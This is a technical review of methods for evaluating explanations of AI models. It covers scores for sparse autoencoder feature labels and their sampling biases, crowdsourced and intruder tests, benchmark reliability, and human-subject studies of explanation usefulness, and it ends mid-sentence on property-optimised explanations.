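Suppose a feature responds to overdue payments, and its ten strongest activations all come from passages about missed mortgage payments. A language model that sees only those ten might label the feature "mortgages". Here is how that label does on 1,000 passages:

| | Label fits | Label doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires strongly | 10 | 0 | 10 |
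| Feature fires weakly | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 70 | 830 | 900 |

The 70 weak activations that the label misses come from passages about unpaid rent, bills and fines. The 70 passages in the bottom row are about mortgages with no missed payments.

A person who rates the label against the ten strongest passages will give it full marks. That rating measures recall, the share of activating passages that the label fits, but only for those ten. Over all 100 activating passages, recall is 30/100 = 0.30. Precision, the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, is also 30/100 = 0.30. Raters who see only activating passages cannot estimate precision, because they never see passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature.

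Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this is a general problem with the most common kind of human evaluation. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 even though the neuron doesn't respond to half of the images, and "dog" has a precision of 1 even though it misses the cat. They tested 18 scores by making correct labels too narrow or too broad, for example by removing a label from half of the inputs it fitted. A sound score should drop in both cases, but only five did so reliably, including correlation over all inputs and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall.

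Detection tests include inactive passages, but the result still depends on how the researcher samples the activating ones. If these are the ten strongest, a judge who applies "mortgages" correctly is right on all of them and on 830/900 = 92% of the inactive passages, for an average of 96%. If they cover all activation strengths, the judge is right on only 30% of them, and the average falls to (30% + 92%)/2 = 61%.

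Broad labels score too well even on the fairer sample. "Mortgages and unpaid debts" fits all 100 activating passages and the same 70 inactive ones, so it averages 96%, yet the feature is inactive in 41% of the passages the label fits. The test understates this error because it gives activating and inactive passages equal weight, although inactive ones are nine times as common in the data.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses much of this by choosing passages from every quarter of the activation range, both to write labels and to test them. It also adds harder inactive passages, in which a similar feature fires. For the overdue-payments feature, these might well include passages about ordinary mortgages. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o reads a feature's strongest contexts and returns a description and a score together, so a feature can score well without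 any check of its weaker activations.

### Crowdsourced ratings beyond the top examples

People can judge precision too, but only if they look at many inputs that don't activate the feature. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in image models and scored explanations by correlation over all images. They estimate that having three raters judge every image for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600. They reduced the cost of their whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

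Most of the reduction in ratings came from choosing images carefully. A random sample often contains no example of a rare concept, which makes the correlation impossible to estimate. The researchers therefore favoured images that activated the neuron strongly and in which SigLIP, an image-recognition model that takes little compute, detected the concept. They then weighted each answer to correct for the uneven sampling. This reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer ratings.

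The rest came from accounting for raters' mistakes. In a trial with five neurons and unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, wrong marks far outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, a typical rater will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

Bayes' rule takes the rarity into account. If two out of three raters report a lizard, a majority vote counts the image as showing one. With a prior of 1%, the probability is

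(0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13) / (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) = 0.06

If all three report one, it rises to 0.75. Combining ratings this way cut the number needed by another factor of about five.

Linear Explanations, a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", produced the best explanations in the full study, ahead of recent methods that use language models. This result needs some caution because one version of the method was trained on SigLIP's outputs, and SigLIP also helped choose the images used in the evaluation. The weights that correct for image selection should prevent that choice from biasing the result. But the researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimates as the prior, which would pull the final ratings towards SigLIP.

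### Intruder tests and agreement with human judges

A label may score low because the feature is incoherent or because the language model described a coherent feature badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these causes by testing features without labels. Their judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, with some tokens highlighted in each, and has to pick the odd one out. The four activating passages in each test come from the same tenth of the activation range, so the method covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

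The intruder test covered 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model did somewhat worse than the people. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign because it suggests that the model isn't relying on patterns too complicated for people to see. The choice of judge matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time.

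The human evidence is thin, however. The judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. On a smaller set of 40 features, their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, but Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's.

In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have picked it out only about 20% of the time. This supports the worry that a label written from a feature's strongest activations may not suit its weaker ones.

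Intruder tests have their own weakness. They measure whether the passages that activate a feature have something in common, but not whether other passages with the same thing in common fail to activate it. The "mammal except pig" feature would score very well, because four passages about mammals are easy to tell from a random fifth.

Two later studies compared people with language models on labelled features. In one of them, *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5-mini's labelling and judging of 30 features, making 450 predictions each. The people and the model agreed on 97.3% of predictions, but their feature scores correlated at only 0.74. The small number of predictions per feature, about 15, helps explain the gap. One disagreement moves a feature's score by 7 percentage points, which can change the order of features with close scores.

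In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 features without seeing the automated scores. One agreed with the system on whether an interpretation passed in 38 cases, and the other in 37. This is good evidence that the score tracks plausibility, but not that it tracks faithfulness.

### Shortcuts and noise in label scores

A judge can also score well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features. The site cuts most of the activating passages so that the token with the strongest activation is in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and inactive passages. The language models that had judged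 the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the site's code. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%, only slightly better than the language models. But a rule that just counts the marks reached 96.9% accuracy, and it doesn't depend on their exact positions in inactive passages.

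The language models may not have used the shortcut. In the few passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely gave the same one. But a rule that ignores the labels scores higher than 83.8%, so that score is weaker evidence for the labels than it appears.

Chen recommends reporting the best such rule alongside every score and rerunning the test with the labels shuffled among features. On passages cut at random points, the commercial model Jev achieved a simulation correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones, over 49 features. The labels therefore carry information about when features fire, but they leave much unpredicted.

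Scores for individual features are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so 1 is perfect and a value near 0 means the variation is almost all noise. The table gives results for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

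| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which activating passages the researchers drew | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely affected simulation and detection scores, but drawing new passages from the same collection changed the ranking of features almost completely. With both methods, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed, although they had agreed best with human scores in a 2024 study. The two studies used different SAEs and texts, so it isn't clear which result would hold elsewhere.

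Label scores are much steadier when averaged over many features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the automated labelling test five times on one SAE and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. He estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs is large enough to trust from a single run of each. An average label score can therefore support a claim about an SAE's features as a group, but a single run is weak grounds for choosing one feature or label over another.

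### Whether better reconstruction brings better features

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to find out whether SAEs that do better on sparsity and reconstruction are also better to use. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One of these, loss recovered, tests reconstruction by its effect on the language model:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

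H_orig is the language model's normal error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when it runs on activations rebuilt by the SAE, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activations. If H_orig is 2.0, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10.0, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10.0)/(2.0 − 10.0) = 95% of the loss.

Other measures assess whether a single feature can identify a known concept, how much absorption occurs, and whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. In the last test, called RAVEL, a successful edit makes the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that people in Paris speak French.

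The SAEs that reconstructed activations best did not always do best on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in nested groups, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the leading designs at the same sparsity, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction would have rejected them. Yet at typical sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and RAVEL.

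As SAEs grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, loss-recovered scores and label scores generally improved, while absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The sampling may explain why label scores missed absorption, since a test with 50 random inactive passages will seldom include the one kind of mammal that a "mammal" feature misses.

The audit by Chanin, who also helped develop SAEBench, weakened part of SAEBench's evidence. It found problems with SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led. Both measure what happens to simple classifiers when the researcher switches features off. At some settings, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The audit did not cover absorption, and it found one form of the concept-identification test to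 be the most reliable measure in the suite. There is therefore still evidence of a mismatch with reconstruction, but from fewer measures.

Improving the training objective sometimes helps. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned SAEs to get a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. For the basic ReLU design, this substantially improved concept identification and RAVEL scores. For TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of active features, some measures rose and others fell.

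Tests on artificial data show most directly that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that another design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true ones.

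Korznikov and colleagues tested whether label scores would detect that SAEs trained on real language models had been prevented from learning properly. They forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point, and the label scores hardly changed, at 0.88 compared with 0.90 for normal training. The restricted SAE could still learn which texts should activate each feature, which is what label scores measure. When the researchers instead fixed those activation patterns at random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Label scores can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, but they give little evidence about whether a feature's direction matches anything the network uses.

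The evidence on practical use is discouraging so far. Chanin cites work in which ordinary logistic regression detected concepts better than classifiers built on SAE features, and prompting steered a model's behaviour better than SAE features did. A feature's meaning may also depend on the kind of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests, which researchers identified in chat conversations but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. Testing the feature's label on new conversations would not have exposed the problem, because they would have been the same kind of text.

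## How well the scores predict human understanding

To test whether a score predicts understanding, researchers have to compare it with a measure of people's understanding. The result depends on which measure they choose, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### What researchers measure in people

| Measure | What the participant does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
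| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output | The explanation may give the output away |
| Counterfactual questions | Says whether a given change would alter the output | Knowing the subject may be enough |
| Stating the rule | Describes what the model relies on | People can use a pattern they cannot put into words |
| Decision accuracy | Makes a real decision with the model's help | Copying a good model is enough to do well |
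| Error detection | Rejects the model's wrong recommendations | Rejecting every recommendation also works |
| Time | Answers while the researcher times them | Fast answers may be careless |
| Ratings | Says how clear or satisfying the explanation is | People may like an explanation they have misunderstood |
| Confidence | Says how sure they are of their decision | Confidence can rise without accuracy |

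Forward simulation is a common test of whether people can predict a model's output, but an explanation can give that output away. For example, a lending model's highlighting might be green for approvals and red for refusals. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) avoid this by showing explanations while people are learning and hiding them during the test. They compare these people with a separate group who learned from the same examples without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instead tests the same people before and after they see explanations. This requires fewer people, but they may improve through practice alone.

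### Simplified tasks and real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four others the AI considered similar. For the rest, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which sometimes exposed a mistake, such as taking beets for bacon.

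In the simulation task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then gave their own answer.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Decision: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
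| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when they made real decisions. They then preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Neither simulation accuracy nor overall decision accuracy would have revealed this. The AI was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy was about 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% = 74% with similar meals and 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% = 73% with ingredient lists.

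Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention, because people have to study the explanation to do a simulation task but can make a decision without reading it. In a small follow-up, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simulation task. This fits the attention account, since thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention than they normally would.

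A weakness of the simulation task, however, was that participants knew the true fat content. They could have predicted 75% of the AI's answers by assuming it was always right, but on average they did worse. The experiment is good evidence that results from a simplified task may not carry over to real decisions, though those from another simplified task might.

The decision task also shows why a baseline matters. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with its answers and explanations. Even with explanations, they did no better than the AI would have done on its own.

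### Predicting, describing and feeling sure

A person can predict a model's decisions well without being able to say how the model works. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to learn how a simulated AI sorted line graphs into two classes. The AI's decision depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and highlighting showed people where to look. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

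Among the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 described the pattern correctly. Another 9 described something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the highlighting without working out what the AI was doing.

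People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their prediction accuracy. When only 55% of the highlighting was correct, participants predicted correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Across all the groups, no self-rating had an average correlation with prediction accuracy above 0.24. The correlations were higher, between 0.28 and 0.43, when the highlighting was fully correct. Researchers would most need the ratings when explanations are faulty, but that is when they were least informative.

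### Complexity and reading time

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) notes that researchers often use low complexity as a stand-in for ease of understanding. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested which kinds of complexity make an explanation harder to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules describing which meals an imaginary alien would like, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a meal, check a suggested meal, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter its reaction. The analysis covers 191 people in three experiments.

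| Change to the explanation | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's result | +1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +0.9 seconds |
| One more new concept, built from several inputs | +5.9 seconds |
| Defining new concepts on their own lines instead of inside the rules | +7.9 seconds |

Only the last two effects remain clear after correcting for the number of tests. The last effect surprised Lage and colleagues, because a separate definition might seem easier to follow.

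These results suggest that counting lines is a poor way to measure effort. Suppose an editor introduces two new concepts, "stable income" and "recent debt", to shorten a lender's rules by five lines. The shorter version would take about 7 seconds longer to use (2 × 5.9 − 5 × 1.0). That estimate is rough because it combines results from separate experiments, but a score based on length would wrongly rate the shorter version as easier to use.

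None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy. This may be because participants had the complete rules in front of them and could work out the answer if they took long enough. Lage and colleagues also told them to put accuracy before speed, and excluded anyone who got too many practice questions wrong. In ordinary use, a reader may stop reading an explanation that takes too long, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect their participants did, and could then make mistakes.

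The type of question mattered more than most of the changes to the rules. Counterfactual questions took 14 to 20 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. An explanation that is simple enough for one type of question may therefore be too complex for another.

Earlier studies that Lage and colleagues cite also had conflicting results about size. In one, longer explanations made it harder for people to predict a model's output. Two others found that larger models are sometimes easier to interpret, and a fourth found that people need complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a system.

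### Faithfulness and usefulness

Colin and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations of image models are more useful. Their 1,150 participants learned to predict a model's output in one of three settings. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts cannot easily tell apart. In the third, it often confused two species of fox.

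Participants had three short training sessions with five images each, and after each session they were tested on seven new images. The usefulness score is roughly their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, averaged over the sessions. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Attribution method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
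|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the best result, people who had seen GradCAM's explanations of the husky and wolf model predicted 84% of its outputs after the last session, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. Highlighting unrelated to the model scored between 0.94 and 1.02, so the gains did not come simply from having something extra to look at.

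Faithfulness, which Colin and colleagues scored with a deletion test, did not predict which methods helped people. Some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. They measured complexity by how well an image of the explanation compressed. Simpler explanations helped more with images of huskies and wolves, and the relationship was strong, but complexity had no clear relationship to usefulness for images of leaves.

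They found a stronger relationship with how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. Highlighting shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which features of that part. Most people can guess the rule if the snow behind a wolf is highlighted, but if a fox's ear is highlighted, they still don't know whether the model uses its shape or its colour. This could explain why no method helped with foxes, although the three settings also differed in other ways, including the model.

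The evidence against faithfulness as a predictor of human understanding is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Each setting compares only six methods, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The methods also produce explanations that look different, so a faithful method could help people less because its highlighting is scattered and hard to read.

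Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the position of the highlighting. They built the data and the AI's rule themselves, so they knew exactly which stretch of each line mattered.

| Highlighting in the right place | Average prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Correct explanations helped people predict the AI, so faithfulness matters in at least this setting, but the benefit did not rise steadily with correctness. People's accuracy fell by almost 15 percentage points when correctness dropped from 100% to 70%. A further drop to 55% made little difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They could not tell whether people did worse at 85% than at 100%. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Real methods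 could plausibly differ in correctness by as much as these two levels do, so the experiment leaves open whether many of the improvements researchers report would matter to users.

Other work compares faithfulness scores with people's ratings or with human-written explanations. For images, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) found that people's ratings were unrelated to ROAD, a score based on removing parts of the image. For text, *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) cites evidence that human-written explanations don't necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This is unsurprising, because a person can explain why a review is positive without knowing which words the model used.

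### Counterfactual scores and people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven scores for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings of the same explanations. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom was poisonous, which obesity category a person belonged to, and whether a patient had heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with a single method and chose 85 that covered the range of resulting scores.

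Each of the 167 participants rated 12 explanations, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw a table of the original and changed features and answered five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and detailed enough. Because the answers tended to rise and fall together, Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a single quality score.

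| Data | Explanations | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |
| All three, overall quality only | 85 | Trust score: 0.31; all others between −0.1 and 0.1 |

The correlations don't carry over from one dataset to another, although those for mushrooms and obesity are not especially weak. Diversity, for example, correlated negatively with ratings of mushroom explanations and positively with ratings of obesity explanations. Opposite effects like these cancel out in the pooled data.

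Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, though this depends on how they coded the ratings. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing it. If low numbers still meant good ratings in the analysis, the preferences were the opposite for both datasets. The average understandability rating of 1.87 fits an unreversed scale better, since on a reversed scale it would mean that most people found the explanations hard to understand. The coding doesn't affect the size of the correlations or the conflict between the datasets.

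Combining the scores did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues trained several kinds of statistical model to predict ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The average R² was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best kind overall.

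In the most fully described example, satisfaction with heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three scores and reached 0.33. That figure is probably too high because it is the best of 127 attempts. The poor averages are not conclusive either, since a model with up to seven inputs and only 25 or 30 examples can easily miss a real relationship.

The study was too small to detect modest effects reliably. Within one dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 or more. With 30 explanations, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.36 and 0.36. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because a good proxy would show a strong correlation, and a correlation below 0.30 would be of little use. But the study could have missed correlations between 0.30 and 0.50, and a proxy in that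 range might still be useful for rejecting the worst explanations.

### Explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy

Ratings from the public may not show whether explanations help people at work. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* therefore tested eight variants of Shapley values with people judging whether cases were risky. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews using data on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each review, they saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then made a decision, said how confident they were and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

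The variants differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The results are odds ratios, adjusted for factors such as case difficulty and the participant's experience. A ratio above 1 means higher odds of a clear explanation, a confident decision or a correct decision. For clarity, the baseline is the average explanation, and for confidence and accuracy, it is no explanation.

| Substitute for a missing feature | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
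|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The mean | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random values from the whole range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from other cases, kept together | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values from other cases, drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from a counterfactual | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

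No variant reliably improved accuracy, but all eight estimated odds ratios for confidence were above 1, and three were around 1.5. If people made half of their decisions with strong confidence when they had no explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%.

However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the zero variant, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.52. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, that range would put their accuracy with explanations between 74% and 86%. The study could therefore have missed a useful benefit, even though it found none.

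*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that these explanations could cause automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The concern is reasonable, but extra confidence does not by itself show over-reliance. To show that, a study would have to separately compare decisions on cases where the model was wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

Standard scores did not predict which explanations participants found clear. Of the eight variants, the zero variant had the best deletion score, but participants found it the least clear. The variant they found clearest did not have the best score for sparsity, deletion, insertion or robustness. For individual reviews, the scores also failed to predict clarity or confidence.

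Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that simpler explanations are easier to use. The study's sparsity score is lower for sparser explanations, so this finding depends on how the researchers interpreted a negative result. The averages for the variants give their interpretation some support. The least sparse variant, which used values from similar cases, produced the highest confidence, and participants tended to find the sparsest one confusing.

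But the chart always contained four features, so this did not test the effect of showing people fewer. The result would therefore be of little use to a lender deciding whether to list two reasons or ten. A sparse attribution would typically have appeared as one long bar and three short ones, and a less sparse one as four bars of similar length. People may have felt less sure when a decision seemed to depend on a single factor.

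### Why a correlation can be weak

A weak correlation may mean the score measures the wrong thing, but it can also come from noisy ratings or explanations that are too similar.

Noise in the ratings makes a correlation look smaller than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Here reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that comes from real differences between explanations. If it is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.35, and a study with 30 explanations would detect it only about half the time. Liedeker and colleagues report low agreement between individual raters and modest reliability for the averages, so they may have missed some real relationships. But such noise doesn't reverse a correlation, so it is a poor explanation for why diversity had opposite results on mushrooms and obesity.

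Comparing only similar explanations has a related effect. Let r be the correlation over a wide range of explanations, and let u be the spread of scores in the study divided by the spread over the wide range. If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter throughout, the study can expect to find

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.70 across the full range of scores, the expected correlation in a study whose scores are only a quarter as spread out is 0.24. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, someone who compared only explanations with 55% and 70% correct highlighting would have concluded that correctness made little difference, but including fully correct ones would have changed that conclusion.

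If a score correlates only weakly with human understanding across a narrow range of scores, it may still be useful for rejecting bad explanations. The weak correlation matters more when researchers use the score to choose the best of several good explanations, because those will usually have similar scores too. Their scores are likely to be especially close if a method has already optimised the explanations for that score. Liedeker and colleagues tested counterfactuals from a method that searches for small changes, so their results may be better evidence about choosing among that method's outputs than about whether small changes are better than large ones.

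If a score correlates weakly with human ratings, researchers cannot use it to predict which explanations people will find clear or satisfying. The score may still measure faithfulness, because ratings reflect plausibility. A weak relationship with forward simulation or error detection is more worrying, because people should do better at those tasks if an explanation contains true information they can use.

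### Scores that agree better with people

Scores seem to agree better with human results when they resemble the task that people have to do. Sun uses a simulatability score, which measures how much better a second model predicts the first model's outputs when it also receives the explanations. She cites earlier work in which simulatability correlated positively with people's ratings of usefulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Faithfulness defined this way should match forward simulation closely, as long as the observer uses explanations as a person would. A language model may not do so, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can bypass the explanation when making predictions.

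Some of the highest reported agreement is with language models, not people. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between its faithfulness score and language models' ratings of 100 explanations. Its only check with people was a small, informal study.

Researchers who rely on automated scores could test them on a sample of their own explanations. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine people about how they evaluate explanations, and all nine said that automated scores and judges were becoming a popular choice. One, an associate professor, usually collects human ratings for a small part of the data and compares them with the automated scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, this check needs about 29 explanations if the correlation is 0.50 and about 85 if it is 0.30. Another interviewee trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement, but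 that mainly tests whether the score favours explanations that look plausible.

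## How a score is optimised, and what happens when it is pushed too far

Researchers can optimise a score for explanation quality in two ways. They can add it to the model's training objective, so that the model becomes easier to explain, or they can leave the model as it is and search for the explanation with the best score.

### Training a model that is easier to explain

*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced tree regularisation, which adds a penalty to a neural network's training objective:

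training loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A neural network has no decision paths, so the researcher trains a decision tree to reproduce the network's yes-or-no predictions and measures the average number of questions the tree asks per input. The penalty is low if a short tree can reproduce the predictions. A crude tree could make a complicated network look simple, so the method in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) always requires the tree to meet the same standard of accuracy.

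Average complexity can be low even when the network is complicated in one region. Suppose explaining a hospital network's predictions takes 2 questions for patients under 65 and 6 for older patients. Removing one question from either group lowers the total by the same amount, so training may simplify the easy group further and leave the hard one unchanged. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) penalises only the most complex region, so the network must become simpler for older patients before the penalty falls. Penalising one region at a time would slow training considerably, so the method includes changes to overcome this.

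Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise a model if simple explanations of it would be inaccurate. For each training example, their method, ExpO, follows four steps:

1. Sample points close to the example.
2. Compute the model's output at each point.
3. Fit a linear model to those outputs.
4. Add the linear model's average squared error to the training loss.

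This pushes the model towards behaving like a straight line around each example. On seven regression datasets, the penalty improved fidelity by at least 25%, and often by more than 50%, with little or no loss of predictive accuracy. In one example from a housing dataset, a version of the penalty that needs less computation cut the explanation's error from 1.15 to 0.02 and shortened the explanation from 11 nonzero numbers to 7.

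Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people benefited. Sixty online workers tried to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, with an explanation showing how much each change should help. They used an ordinary model and a penalised model side by side. The 54 workers in the final analysis needed an average of 8.00 changes with the penalised model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which model's explanations were more useful, 28 chose the penalised model, 11 chose the ordinary one and 15 had no preference.

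Plumb and colleagues conclude that fidelity and stability remain good proxies even after direct optimisation. Their result is evidence that optimising a score can help people, but the task closely matched what the score measures. ExpO rewards explanations that predict the effect of small changes, which is what participants needed to know. The result is weak evidence on whether an auditor would find a forbidden feature faster. The two explanations also described different models, so part of the benefit may have come from a smoother model that was easier to steer.

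### Optimising the explanation of a fixed model

Property Optimised Explanations (POE), the method of Tadesse and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and searches for the feature attribution that minimises a weighted sum:

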